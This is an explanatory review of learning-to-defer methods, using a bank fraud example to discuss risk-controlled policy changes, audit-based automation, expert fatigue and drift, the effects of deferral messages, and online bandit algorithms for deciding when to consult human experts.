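Suppose the bank's current rule leaves a random 10% of a certain type of application to the model, which is wrong about 8% of them, and sends the rest to analysts, who are wrong about 5%. The overall error rate is 5.3%. A new rule would leave 40% to the model. It would use the model four times as often as before and analysts two-thirds as often, so the bank can reweight past errors to estimate the new rate:

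4 × 0.1 × 8% + (2/3) × 0.9 × 5% = 6.2%

If the bank's tolerance is 6%, the new rule is too aggressive. Leaving a third of these applications to the model would only just meet that tolerance, with no safety margin.

Testing many rules and picking the most aggressive one that appears safe favours rules whose risk was underestimated by chance. Prinster and colleagues therefore start with cautious rules and move towards aggressive ones, require every rule along the way to pass the safety test, and add a margin for error. In experiments on designing biological molecules, moderate risk limits even improved the results, because the system wasted fewer tests on designs that couldn't work.

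The method controls the risk the bank creates by changing its policy. It assumes that the environment doesn't change, so it doesn't control the risk from fraudsters changing their behavior.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proposes a framework for the second problem. It uses a model's score to rank cases, but permission to automate them depends on recent random audits. Any group of cases without enough evidence stays with analysts.

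Responsibility is split in advance. Risk managers set the highest acceptable error rate, the required confidence and an allowance for how fast the error rate might be rising. The operations team supplies the audit rate, the delay before outcomes arrive and the limit on review work. The system may automate a group of decisions only if

upper estimate of the audited error rate + allowance × average age of the audits ≤ acceptable error rate

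In one example with online payments, 6,643 audits found 85 errors, a rate of 1.28%. The upper estimate was 1.906%, below the 2% limit, so with an allowance of zero, the system could approve payments with low fraud scores. It approved 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments and sent the other 490 to analysts, who also audited 308 of the approved ones. People therefore reviewed 24.4% of the payments. The error rate among the approved payments later turned out to be 1.48%.

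The audits were 15.21 days old on average. If the risk managers had assumed that the error rate could rise by 0.01 percentage points a day, the total would have been 1.906 + 0.152 = 2.058%, and the system couldn't have approved this group. A group with even lower scores might still have passed.

Any guarantee about today's decisions requires an assumption about how quickly fraud can change, and no amount of past data can replace that assumption. Deng proves this by describing two situations with identical records so far. In one, all the payments the system is approving today are honest, and in the other they are all fraudulent.

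Setting the allowance too low is dangerous. In a stress test with an unsafe current error rate, the system wrongly authorised automation at most 4% of the time with the correct allowance, but up to 61% of the time with half that allowance. An allowance 50% too large almost eliminated wrong authorisations, but the system then recognised safe automation only 1.2% of the time, compared with 29.5% under the correct allowance. Deng requires managers to set the allowance before they see the audit errors, so that they can't choose a value to get the answer they want.

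Audits take up the time of the same analysts that automation is meant to free. When outcomes for the online payments arrived after three days, auditing 5% of payments meant that humans reviewed 27.0% in total. Auditing 10% reduced the total to 23.2%, because better evidence allowed more automation, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%.

Keeping every unsupported case in review can also overwhelm the analysts. In one set of card transactions, analysts had to review 46% on average, but in at least one period in twenty they had to review every transaction. A bank that uses this framework still needs a fallback for days when there are more cases than its analysts can review.

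These results come from historical data with simulated audits, and other organisations can't copy a threshold from them. Deng had expected that an allowance equal to 10% of the acceptable error rate per period would stop all automation. It did in three datasets, but in a fourth, the synthetic bank applications that Pearson's experiment also draws on, the system still automated 99.2% of decisions. The audited error rates there were so far below the limits that the allowance made almost no difference.

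## What if the human's reliability changes?

A bank can use random audits to detect a rise in its model's error rate. Its analysts' error rates can rise too, sometimes within a single morning. An ordinary L2D system can't respond to this, because it uses the same estimate of a person's accuracy at every hour of the day. The deferral policy can also affect people's accuracy through how much work it sends them and how it presents that work.

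### A rule that depends on time

Under the static rule, a system defers when a, the expert's chance of being right about a case, is at least as high as p, the model's. Mou and colleagues let the expert's chance vary with time, so the system should defer case x at time t when

a(x, t) ≥ p(x)

The model's chance has no t because they assume that the task stays the same and only the person changes.

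Suppose a model is right about a certain kind of chest X-ray 88% of the time, and 20 such images arrive in each two-hour period of a radiologist's shift.

| Period starts | Radiologist right | Model right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | 0.94 | 0.88 | Radiologist |
| 10:00 | 0.91 | 0.88 | Radiologist |
| 12:00 | 0.85 | 0.88 | Model |
| 14:00 | 0.90 | 0.88 | Radiologist |
| 16:00 | 0.82 | 0.88 | Model |

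The radiologist's average is 0.884, so ordinary L2D defers all 100 images and gets 88.4 right on average. The time-dependent rule gets 90.2 right.

The whole gain comes from the two periods when the radiologist is less accurate than the model. If a radiologist's accuracy fell from 0.98 to 0.90 over the day, they would be making five times as many errors by the end, but the system should still defer every image.

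Mou and colleagues built two versions of a system that follows this rule. Both use Mozannar and Sontag's softmax loss but compute the deferral score differently. The simpler version has one classifier and a separate deferral output for each step, so a sequence of 50 images requires 50 deferral outputs. The 30th output is trained only on the expert's performance at step 30. This version can't react when the expert has an unusually bad day, and it has no deferral output for a 51st image.

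The other version uses a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary and updates it at each case with the features of the new image and whether the expert's previous answer was right. During training, the network receives the result of every answer. In use, it receives results only for cases that the system deferred and someone then checked, so it reuses the last known result until the next one arrives.

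### Three experiments with drifting experts

The first experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs. Mou and colleagues took the nine CIFAR-10H annotators whose accuracy had fallen sharply during a session, added nine with similar falls who had failed the dataset's attention checks, and chose three of these 18. Annotator 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Annotator 1004 had one brief lapse and recovered, and annotator 54 declined in the second half before partly recovering. For each of them, a simulated expert followed the real accuracy curve, compressed from 200 answers to 50 steps. The table shows the whole system's accuracy in per cent.

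| Annotator | Ordinary L2D | One output per step | Recurrent network | Recurrent network, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.38 | 93.83 | 93.70 | 93.34 |
| 1004 | 91.51 | 93.52 | 93.66 | 93.62 |
| 54 | 93.93 | 94.86 | 94.84 | 94.80 |

Both versions beat ordinary L2D every time. But the gain is largest for annotator 454, who passed only six of ten attention checks, and is less than one point for annotator 54.

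Withholding all feedback lowered the recurrent network's score by at most 0.36 points. The network had learned when each annotator's accuracy tends to drop, so it could predict the drop mostly from the position in the sequence. This is useful for a bank, because fraud outcomes arrive late. If an analyst's accuracy reliably dips after lunch, the bank can plan for it without checking that day's decisions, though it would still need enough verified past decisions to find the pattern.

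Feedback matters more when people depart from their usual pattern. When Mou and colleagues lowered the expert's accuracy by 15 points for five steps, the benefit of feedback rose from 0.03 to 0.39 points for annotator 1004. But the recurrent network's lead over ordinary L2D during the dip shrank from 2.15 to 0.74 points, so it corrected for only part of the drop. The network could also reduce performance outside the range of its training. In one test, the sequence ran ten steps longer than in training, and annotator 54's accuracy was ten points below its last learned level. Over those steps, the recurrent network did 1.58 points worse than ordinary L2D, while the simpler version, which reused its last output, did 0.20 points better.

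A simulated expert is equally likely to be wrong about any image at a given step, whereas real people find some images harder than others. Mou and colleagues therefore replayed the annotators' actual answers. The recurrent network raised accuracy from 87.7% to 91.5% for annotator 454, from 89.0% to 90.8% for annotator 1004, and from 95.3% to 96.1% for annotator 54, although the last gain could be due to chance. The accuracy curves used in training came from these same 200 answers per person. The replay therefore shows that the method works when some images are harder than others, but not that an annotator's accuracy would decline at the same point in another session.

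The second experiment used the CheXpert collection of chest X-rays, where the system judges 14 possible findings. Mou and colleagues took the shape of the drift from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which compared each preliminary report with the version a senior colleague had approved. The two versions matched less closely as the day went on, though agreement partly recovered around lunch.

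In experiments that trained a separate model for each weekday, the average AUROC (the same ranking measure as the AUC in the fraud experiment) rose from 0.792 to 0.837 with one output per step and to 0.836 with the recurrent network. With a curve from an emergency department, it rose from 0.774 to 0.807 and 0.806, respectively.

These gains depend on exaggerated drift. When Mou and colleagues scaled the curve to the accuracy range of real CheXpert radiologists, the changes were too small to affect who should decide. They therefore multiplied the differences between weekdays by two and the differences within a day by six, or by three for the emergency department. The resulting expert's accuracy ranges from chance to perfect within a week. They call this a stress test, and the need for it suggests that a hospital whose radiologists drift by ordinary amounts might gain little.

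In the third experiment, the system classified tweets as hate speech, merely offensive language or neither, in sequences of ten. The three simulated experts followed invented accuracy curves. The first expert's accuracy fell steadily from 100% to 55%, the second's rose briefly and then fell with fatigue, and the third's rose with practice. The recurrent network beat ordinary L2D by 1.35, 1.33 and 0.88 points respectively.

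### Fatigue from the deferred cases

In the work of Mou and colleagues, the expert's accuracy changes with time, and the system only reacts to those changes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that each deferred case tires the expert a little, so every deferral affects the ones after it.

In their model, a person's accuracy first rises as they settle into the task. After the peak, accuracy after n deferred cases is

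base + (peak − base) / (1 + e^(k(n − h)))

Here h is the number of cases after which accuracy has fallen halfway from the peak to the base, and k sets how steeply it falls. With a peak of 1.0, a base of 0.7, k = 0.1 and h = 75, accuracy is 0.98 after 50 cases, 0.85 after 75 and 0.72 after 100.

When the human's reliability changes with workload, the best policy has to account for how deferring a case affects later ones. Suppose an analyst is right 95% of the time on the first four cases they review each day and 85% of the time after that. The model is 90% accurate on the four applications that arrive in the morning and 70% accurate on the four that arrive in the afternoon. Ordinary L2D with up-to-date estimates would defer all eight, for an expected gain of 4 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.15 = 0.8 correct decisions over the model alone. Deferring only the afternoon applications gains 4 × 0.25 = 1.0 with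 half as many reviews, because the analyst is still 95% accurate when they arrive.

Zhang and colleagues train such a policy by reinforcement learning. The policy's inputs are the current case and the number of cases deferred so far, and it receives a reward for each correct decision. A penalty grows during training whenever the share of deferred cases is outside a chosen range. Training covers many randomly drawn fatigue curves, so that the policy can work with a new person whose fatigue pattern hasn't been measured.

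The table shows accuracy on the CIFAR-100 photographs, in per cent, averaged over all levels of coverage. Training and testing used the same fatigue pattern.

| Simulated expert | Best static L2D method | Fatigue-aware method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 78.78 | 79.58 |
| Tires normally | 73.10 | 76.93 |
| Tires quickly | 67.36 | 72.36 |

The method helps most when people tire quickly. On three smaller datasets with a mix of fatigue patterns, it beat the best alternative by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

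Zhang and colleagues also tried a fatigue curve from real mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row. Their method again did best. But they applied this curve to a simulated expert looking at slides of colon tissue, with errors spread at random over the images, so the test still doesn't include a real person's decisions.

The two approaches make different assumptions about why accuracy changes.

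| | Mou and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy depends on | Position in the sequence | Number of cases deferred so far |
| Deferring a case affects later accuracy | No | Yes |
| Recovery during a session | Possible, if the training data show it | None |
| Information needed during use | The time step, and recent results if available | A count of deferred cases |

Counting cases makes more sense for someone who reads a hundred mammograms without a break than for the bank's analysts, who review eight applications a day and may be tired from other work or a bad night before they open the first one. Neither paper compares its method with the other's. Both use L2D systems that ignore changes in the expert as baselines, and any reasonable adjustment might beat those.

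Fatigue also matters for policy switching. If a new app brings in unfamiliar applications, a hard switch sends more of them to analysts, and these probably take more effort than ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues, however, treat every case as equally tiring. The switch uses each analyst's long-run average reliability, which may be too high at the end of a day of unfamiliar cases.

### How people respond to a deferral message

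Most L2D methods learn a person's accuracy from decisions made without AI and assume it will stay the same once the system starts deferring. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested this assumption with 198 online participants, who looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. A model had deferred all 80 photographs. With each photograph, participants saw no message, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both the note and the prediction.

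Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they saw no message and 61.9% when they were told only that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues suggest that this message made people expect a hard image and concentrate more.

Showing the prediction lowered accuracy overall. On images the model had got wrong, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing and 8.7 points lower than with no message. On images it had got right, seeing the prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points. People already tended to agree with the model when it was right, so fewer of them had a wrong answer that the prediction could correct.

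The study used images chosen so that the model was right on exactly half of them. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing predictions would start to help once the model was right on 63% of the deferred images. This model was right on 57.7% of all the images it deferred, so the bank's equivalent would still do better to hide the prediction. With a more accurate model, showing it could be better.

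One study found that the note itself can do harm. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Half of the clinicians saw the model's scores for all three conditions. For the other half, the system hid the wrong scores and a few correct ones, and displayed a note that it was deferring to the clinician. The table shows the results for conditions on which the system would defer.

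| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | System defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Another possibility is that the scores still on display drew attention to the other conditions. The Serengeti study asked only one question per image, so when the AI deferred, nothing else on the screen competed for attention.

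The fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or loss of interest could explain some of the change. Missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before and by 13 points among the others. People may learn from experience to interpret a deferral correctly, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and more older clinicians, and the study was too small to test the difference.

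For a deferral policy, the kind of error can matter as much as the number of errors. Suppose the bank defers 100 applications, 12 of them fraudulent, and the message makes analysts miss an extra 11% of the fraud, or about 1.3 cases. If a false alarm costs 0.057 times as much as a missed fraud, the bank would have to avoid about 23 false alarms to offset the extra missed fraud.

### When most deferred cases have the same answer

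People may also respond to the mix of cases they receive. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) showed that deferral policies can make this mix very uneven. In a set of chest X-rays, only 3.21% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When 10% of all images went to humans, three deferral methods sent them 38% to 48% of the images with this condition. In a set of galaxy photographs, making one class rare in the training data raised its share of the deferred images from about half to about 90% for two of the methods.

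They then asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each, one saw 90% smooth galaxies, and one saw 90% non-smooth. Nobody received feedback. Average accuracy was 75% in the group with the even mix, and 65% and 66% in the other two.

People who saw mostly smooth galaxies recognised 62% of the smooth ones, compared with 72% in the even group, but they got 86% of the rare non-smooth ones right. Research on airport screening would instead predict that people miss the rare class. These figures imply that they called only about 57% of the galaxies smooth when 90% were. Pesenti and colleagues think they expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row, as students do when a multiple-choice test has too many Cs. In the uneven groups, a change of answer was more likely to be wrong after a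 longer run of identical answers. This analysis was exploratory, and the participants were not experts.

If analysts react in the same way, their measured accuracy depends partly on the policy that chose their cases. The bank might measure an analyst's accuracy under L2D, when half of the deferred applications are fraudulent. If it then switches to rejection learning and nine-tenths of the applications the analyst receives are honest, the old figure may be wrong even though the analyst is as skilled and alert as before. Telling analysts what mix to expect might help. Pesenti and colleagues suggest it but haven't tested it.

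### Choosing the message as part of the policy

If people's answers depend on what they see, the system can choose what to show them as well as whether to defer. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) treats each option as a package that specifies whether to consult a person, what to show them, and how to combine their answer with the model's. The system learns from past interactions how likely each package is to lead to a correct final answer on each kind of case. It then chooses the package that minimizes expected error plus a penalty for consulting someone. If analysts become busier, the bank can raise that penalty without retraining anything.

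Gao and colleagues tested this mainly on a simulator fitted to records of people who judged an item, saw AI advice and could then change their answer. On a task of recognising sarcasm, with no penalty for consulting people, the best version was right 80.6% of the time and consulted someone in 9.9% of cases, compared with 79.2% and 22.7% for the strongest alternative. On a task about art, the method brought almost no gain. These consultation rates include only second consultations, since every case started with a person's own judgement.

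The system can learn the effect of a message only if the past data include people who saw it. Some messages in these experiments also display a confidence level that differs from the model's own. This may improve decisions on average, but a doctor or fraud analyst who found out might stop believing the display altogether, and a simulator fitted to past behaviour wouldn't predict that.

Repeated use could also change people's reactions in other ways. Of the 50 works reviewed in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026), only 11 observed people over more than one episode, and only 10 modelled uncertainty about the human.

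### Less oversight when the model is wrong

When a system lowers its estimate of a person's accuracy, it gives more cases to the model. Mou and colleagues warn that this can reduce human oversight when the model is the one making mistakes. Their method has this risk because it assumes the task never changes.

Suppose a new kind of fraud makes a group of 100 applications harder for both the analysts and the model to judge. The analysts' accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.80 and the model's from 0.85 to 0.60. The bank phones applicants to check some of the analysts' decisions, so the analysts' decline soon appears in its records. But its estimate of the model's accuracy comes from old data and stays at 0.85. The system compares 0.85 with 0.80 and leaves all 100 applications to the model, which gets 60 right where the analysts would have got 80. The error tends to last, because a system that has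 stopped deferring gets no new evidence about the analysts unless it sends them some cases.

Using agreement with the model as a quick substitute for real outcomes would make this worse. Each correct override would count as the analyst's mistake, so the analysts who caught the new fraud would look the least reliable.

Testing analysts on old cases with known answers offers some protection, because the bank shouldn't move work to the model if analysts still do well on those cases. The bank could also stop updating its estimates of the analysts' accuracy whenever many applications look unfamiliar, since a fall in measured accuracy is then hard to interpret.

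Zhang and colleagues' method sets a minimum number of cases for a person to decide, which stops human review from shrinking to nothing. But the method doesn't specify which cases, so a system could meet the minimum with easy ones while the model makes its mistakes on the rest.

Mou and colleagues recommend that experts always be able to override the system. This helps only if the experts can see the model's decisions, but under deferral nobody looks at the cases the model decides. The bank would need to show analysts a sample of those decisions, or at least tell them when it has reduced their share of the work and why.

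Instead of giving a tired analyst's cases to the model, the bank could also pass them to a colleague, hold them until the next morning or let the analyst take a break. The experiments on drift and fatigue don't include these options, and a break would have no effect in the fatigue model, where people recover only between sessions.

All of these responses require a record of how accurate each person is at different times of day. An employer could use the same record to rank staff or justify dismissals, so Mou and colleagues say it should be used only to decide who handles which case.

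## How can a deferral policy learn from partial feedback?

The bank learns about an analyst's accuracy only from the cases that analyst decides. Once the bank knows an application's true outcome, it can check its model's prediction no matter who made the decision, because running the model takes very little compute, but it can't check what an analyst would have decided about an application the analyst never saw.

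### An analyst who recovers unnoticed

Suppose a bank analyst reviews all 40 applications of a certain type that arrive each week and decides 92% of them correctly. The model would decide 85% correctly. The analyst then takes on extra duties, gets tired, and falls to 75%. The system detects this and gives all 40 applications to the model. Ten weeks later the analyst is rested and back at 92%, but the latest results on record come from the tired period because the analyst no longer reviews these applications. The model therefore keeps them, and the bank makes 40 × 0.07 = 2.8 fewer correct decisions a week for as long as this continues.

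Exploratory deferral addresses this by sending the analyst a few randomly chosen cases even though the current estimates favour the model. The table assumes that the bank needs 40 fresh results to recognise the recovery. For an analyst who is right 92% of the time, an accuracy estimate from 40 results has a standard error of about four percentage points, which is usually small enough to tell 92% from 75%.

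| Share deferred at random | Correct decisions lost while the analyst is tired | Weeks to notice the recovery | Correct decisions lost in those weeks | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Never | 2.8 a week | Keeps growing |
| 10% | 4 | 10 | 25.2 | 29.2 |
| 25% | 10 | 4 | 8.4 | 18.4 |
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 2.8 | 22.8 |

The best exploration rate depends on how long the analyst stays tired, and nobody knows that in advance. If the fatigue had lasted a year instead of ten weeks, exploring at 10% would have lost about 46 correct decisions and exploring at 25% about 60. Late outcomes add to these losses. If each result took 30 days to arrive, the 25% rate would lose about nine more correct decisions before the bank noticed the recovery.

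### Two kinds of regret

Regret measures how much a learner loses by not knowing the best choice in advance. Regret against the best fixed choice is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the single option that would have done best over the whole period. Regret against a changing choice, also called shifting or tracking regret, compares the learner's total loss with that of a sequence of options instead.

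The same policy can look very different when its regret is measured against the best fixed choice and against the best changing choice. Over the ten weeks when the analyst is tired and the ten weeks after the recovery, the model would make 120 errors on 800 applications and the analyst 132, so the model is the best fixed choice. Using the model for the first ten weeks and the analyst for the next ten would lead to 92 errors. A policy that never goes back to the analyst therefore has a regret of zero against the best fixed choice and 28 against the changing one. Exploring at 25% leads to about 110 errors, which is 10 fewer than the best fixed choice and 18 more than the changing one.

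No method can keep up with a comparison sequence of choices that may change at every case. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with random labels and experts who are always wrong. Some sequence of choices gets every case right by luck, while with two labels any learner is wrong at least half the time. Guarantees therefore restrict the comparison, for instance to sequences with few changes. The aim is then for total regret to grow more slowly than the number of cases, T, so that average regret per case approaches zero.

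### Fixed share

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, consider sequences that divide into segments, each with its own best option. An "expert" in their work can be a person, a program or a fixed rule. Their fixed-share algorithm keeps one weight per option, and the weights can serve as the probabilities of choosing each one. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, write the algorithm as two updates after every round:

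loss update: v(j) = p(j) · e^(−η · loss(j)) / Σ p(i) · e^(−η · loss(i))

share update: new p(j) = (1 − α) · v(j) + α / d

Here p(j) is the weight of option j, d is the number of options, η sets how strongly a loss lowers a weight, and α is the share of the total weight that the algorithm spreads evenly over all options. With α = 0, only the loss update remains. This is the older Hedge algorithm, which is designed to perform nearly as well as the best fixed option, as *Cost-Sensitive Online Window Size Selection for Portfolio Management* (2026) explains.

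Suppose the options are the model and the analyst, η is 0.5, and the tired period has pushed the analyst's weight down to 0.001. Under Hedge, the analyst would have to be right and the model wrong in 14 cases in a row before the analyst's weight passed one half. If a longer tired period had pushed the weight down to 0.000001, it would take 28 such cases. With α = 0.1, the share update lifts the weight from 0.001 to about 0.051, and five such cases are enough. The length of the tired period hardly matters, because no weight can fall below 0.05. But the worse option also keeps at least 5% of the choices when nothing is changing.

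Tracking changes is much harder, as the bounds of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show. For 800 decisions between two options, with well-chosen settings, Hedge makes at most about 17 more errors on average than the best fixed option, while fixed share makes at most about 78 more than the best sequence with one change. These are worst-case limits, and the second is too loose to show whether fixed share would help in the example, where switching at the right moment saves only 28 errors. Choosing η and α well requires some idea of how many changes to expect. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) mentions a later method, AdaNormalHedge, that has no such settings.

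The loss update is hard to use for deferral mainly because it requires the loss of every option in every round. The bank would need an analyst's answer to every application, including those the model decides, so it would save no review time. The same problem arises if the bank uses fixed share to choose between deferral policies such as L2D and rejection learning. The bank can score both policies on an application that both would leave to the model, but it needs an analyst's answer if only one would defer it.

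### Paying to switch

*Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) describes an investor who follows one of several financial advisers each day. If the investor sees every adviser's advice, they can later work out what following each one would have cost. This is called full feedback. If the investor buys advice from only one adviser a day, they don't find out how the others would have done. This is called bandit feedback, a name that comes from slot machines, where a gambler sees only the payout of the machine they play.

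Dekel and colleagues add a penalty of one unit each time the player changes options. They measure regret, which is the player's total loss, including penalties, minus the loss of the best fixed option. Against the worst possible sequence of losses, the lowest achievable regret over T decisions grows like √T with full feedback, whether or not switching is penalized. With bandit feedback, it also grows like √T without the penalty, but it grows like T^(2/3) with the penalty, apart from logarithmic factors. Over a million decisions, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

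The proof uses losses that rise and fall together for all options, with one option always slightly better. A player who stays with one option can't tell whether a low loss means the option is good or all losses are low at that time. The bank would have the same problem if an analyst's accuracy rose from 88% to 91% in a week when the applications may have been easier. The player has to switch to learn which option is better, because comparing losses just before and just after a switch removes most of the shared movement.

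*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) explains where the exponent comes from. Suppose the better option's advantage is about T^(−1/3) per round, which is 0.01 when T is a million. Finding that option takes on the order of T^(2/3) = 10,000 switches, which add 10,000 units of loss. A player who switches much less often can't identify the better option and loses about 0.01 in each of the million rounds, which also adds up to 10,000.

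*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) proves that for a given number of options the exact rate is (T / log T)^(2/3). Gan shows that the usual method, which divides time into blocks and keeps one option throughout each, is slightly wasteful. The improved method switches at random times, at most four times per block, and gives most weight to the results next to a switch. It also briefly tries another option, and is more likely to do so after a large loss.

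The T^(2/3) rate applies to the worst case. *An Algorithm for Stochastic and Adversarial Bandits with Switching Costs* (2021) reports that penalizing switches does not substantially change the growth rate if each option's losses come from a fixed distribution. The bank also has an advantage over the player in the proof, because when an analyst decides an application and the outcome arrives, the bank can score the model on the same application. An easy week therefore doesn't hide which of the two is better. However, these results concern the best fixed option. Adapting as an analyst's performance declines and recovers is harder, and handover time also makes frequent switching impractical.

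### Online L2D with varying experts

Dang and colleagues' algorithm applies bandit feedback directly to L2D. Each case comes with a list of available experts. The system computes a linear score for every label and every available expert, and usually takes the option with the highest score. With probability γ, it instead picks at random from all the options. It then observes only whether the chosen option was right and, if it deferred, the consultation cost.

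Because the system chooses some options much more often than others, it divides each result by the probability of having made that choice. Suppose the bank has two labels and three analysts on duty, and γ is 0.2. Random picks give each of the five options a probability of 0.04, and the highest-scoring option gets an additional 0.8. A result from any analyst who isn't the highest-scoring option is therefore multiplied by 25 in the update. This weighting makes the estimates right on average, but one lucky decision can change the scores a lot. The training loss leaves out absent experts, so they aren't penalised for being away.

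Dang and colleagues prove that expected regret over T cases, measured against the best fixed rule of the same linear form, grows no faster than T^(2/3). The main schedule sets γ, the probability of a random choice, to t^(−1/3) at case t, capped at one half, so about 150 of the first 1,000 choices are random. These random choices alone cause regret of order T^(2/3).

If the exploration rate falls over time, the policy is slow to detect that the analyst has recovered. By case 100,000, γ is about 2%. With five options, an analyst who isn't the favourite then gets an exploratory case about once in 230 applications, so collecting 40 results would take about 9,300 applications. The guarantee permits this delay because it compares the policy with a fixed rule. That rule may use the date or other information about the system's state as an input, but a linear rule can't follow a decline and a recovery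 unless some input indicates them.

The theorem has other conditions that a bank may not meet. One linear rule has to minimise the training loss on every case at once. The sequence of cases and the experts' reliability also can't depend on the system's choices, so the theorem doesn't cover analysts who tire because the system sends them work.

Regret grows only like √T under an extra condition. Each label's score is its probability, and each available expert's score is close to that expert's chance of being right when the consultation cost is low. The condition requires a single label or expert to account for nearly all of the total score. Because the label probabilities alone add up to 1, this can happen only if one label is almost certain and every available expert is nearly always wrong or has an extremely high consultation cost. The faster rate therefore covers situations where deferring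 is hardly ever worthwhile. Dang and colleagues call this a theoretical regime and don't suggest that their experiments satisfy the condition.

The main experiment sorts 100,000 news articles into four topics with three simulated experts. Each expert starts out perfect on two topics and guesses on the others. During the run, each expert's strengths move to other topics, and its chance of being available starts at 70% and then varies. Accuracy rose over time, and the experts were usually right on the articles the system sent them. The system therefore tracked gradual changes in the experts' strengths, but it used a different update rule and exploration schedule from those in the main theorem.

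Another experiment used human labels for CIFAR-10 photographs, with noise added to the images. Dang and colleagues combined the annotators into three "experts" and replaced some of their answers with errors, which lowered each expert's average accuracy to about 44%. The experts' accuracy and availability stayed fixed. The baseline used the model when the model's confidence was at least 0.5 and otherwise picked an expert at random.

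| | Learned policy | Confidence baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.2% | 61.5% |
| Average loss, including consultation costs | 0.395 | 0.413 |
| Share of images sent to experts | 95% | 55% |
| Accuracy of the three experts on images sent to them | 73%, 80%, 58% | 42%, 35%, 43% |

The learned policy was much better than the baseline at matching images to experts, but it sent nearly every image to an expert. The baseline's figures imply that the model was right on well over 80% of the images the baseline left to it. A policy that left those images to the model and matched only the rest to experts would probably have beaten both. The bank can defer only one application in five, so it couldn't use the learned policy as it stands.

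### Learning about experts without asking them

A policy can infer an unconsulted expert's performance from other evidence instead of exploring. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for forecasting a number, such as tomorrow's electricity demand. In each round, the system either issues its own forecast or pays a fee for an expert's. It always learns the true value afterwards, but it sees an expert's forecast only if it paid for it. It also has an archive from before deployment of every available expert's forecast for each date.

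From the archive, the system fits a model with three hidden parts. A shared state describes whatever moves all the experts together, such as a cold spell that affects every demand forecast. Each expert also has a private state for variation that belongs to that expert alone. Finally, a hidden regime, such as ordinary demand or a holiday period, determines how both kinds of state develop and how noisy the forecasts are. Leaving out input features and a transformation that keeps values within bounds, the equations are

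shared(t) = A · shared(t − 1) + noise

private(k, t) = C · private(k, t − 1) + noise

forecast(k, t) − reference(t) = b(k) · shared(t) + private(k, t) + noise

The reference is a simple forecast, which in the experiments is the previous value. A, C and the size of the noise depend on the regime, and b(k) measures how strongly the shared state affects expert k. The true value also depends on the shared state, so every outcome gives some information about all the experts.

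Consulting one expert also changes the system's beliefs about the others. If the system consults expert 1, its expectation of expert 2's forecast changes by

(covariance of the two forecasts / variance of expert 1's forecast) × (expert 1's actual forecast − its expected value)

Suppose the system expects expert 1 to forecast 50, both experts' forecasts have a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is 0.8. Expert 1 then forecasts 53. The system raises its expected forecast for expert 2 by 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, and the variance of expert 2's forecast falls by 0.8² = 64%, from 4 to 1.44. Part of the change carries over to the next round because the hidden states persist. The same update applies to an expert who is away, so the system has a current estimate when that expert returns.

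To decide whether to consult an expert, the system computes the expected squared error of the expert's forecast before seeing it:

(difference between the expected forecast and the expected outcome)² + variance of the forecast + variance of the outcome − 2 · covariance of forecast and outcome

Suppose the outcome has a variance of 4, so the system's own best forecast has an expected squared error of 4. An expert's forecast has the same mean and variance as the outcome. If its covariance with the outcome is 3, its expected squared error is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2. Adding a fee of 0.5 brings the total to 2.5, so the system should consult the expert. If the covariance is 1, the expert's expected error is 6 and the system should use its own forecast. The system always chooses the option with the lowest expected sum of error and fee, and never explores at random.

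Montreuil and colleagues prove that regret can still grow like √T under either of two sets of conditions. Under the first, one of the candidate models is exactly right, and the outcomes that the system always sees are enough to identify whatever makes one option better than another. Under the second, some candidates are very accurate, and the archive contains enough evidence to rule out the inaccurate ones before deployment. Regret is measured against a demanding benchmark, a policy that has the same information as the system, also knows the true probabilities, and can change its choice every round. Changes in which expert is best don't add to the regret bound as long as the model predicts them well.

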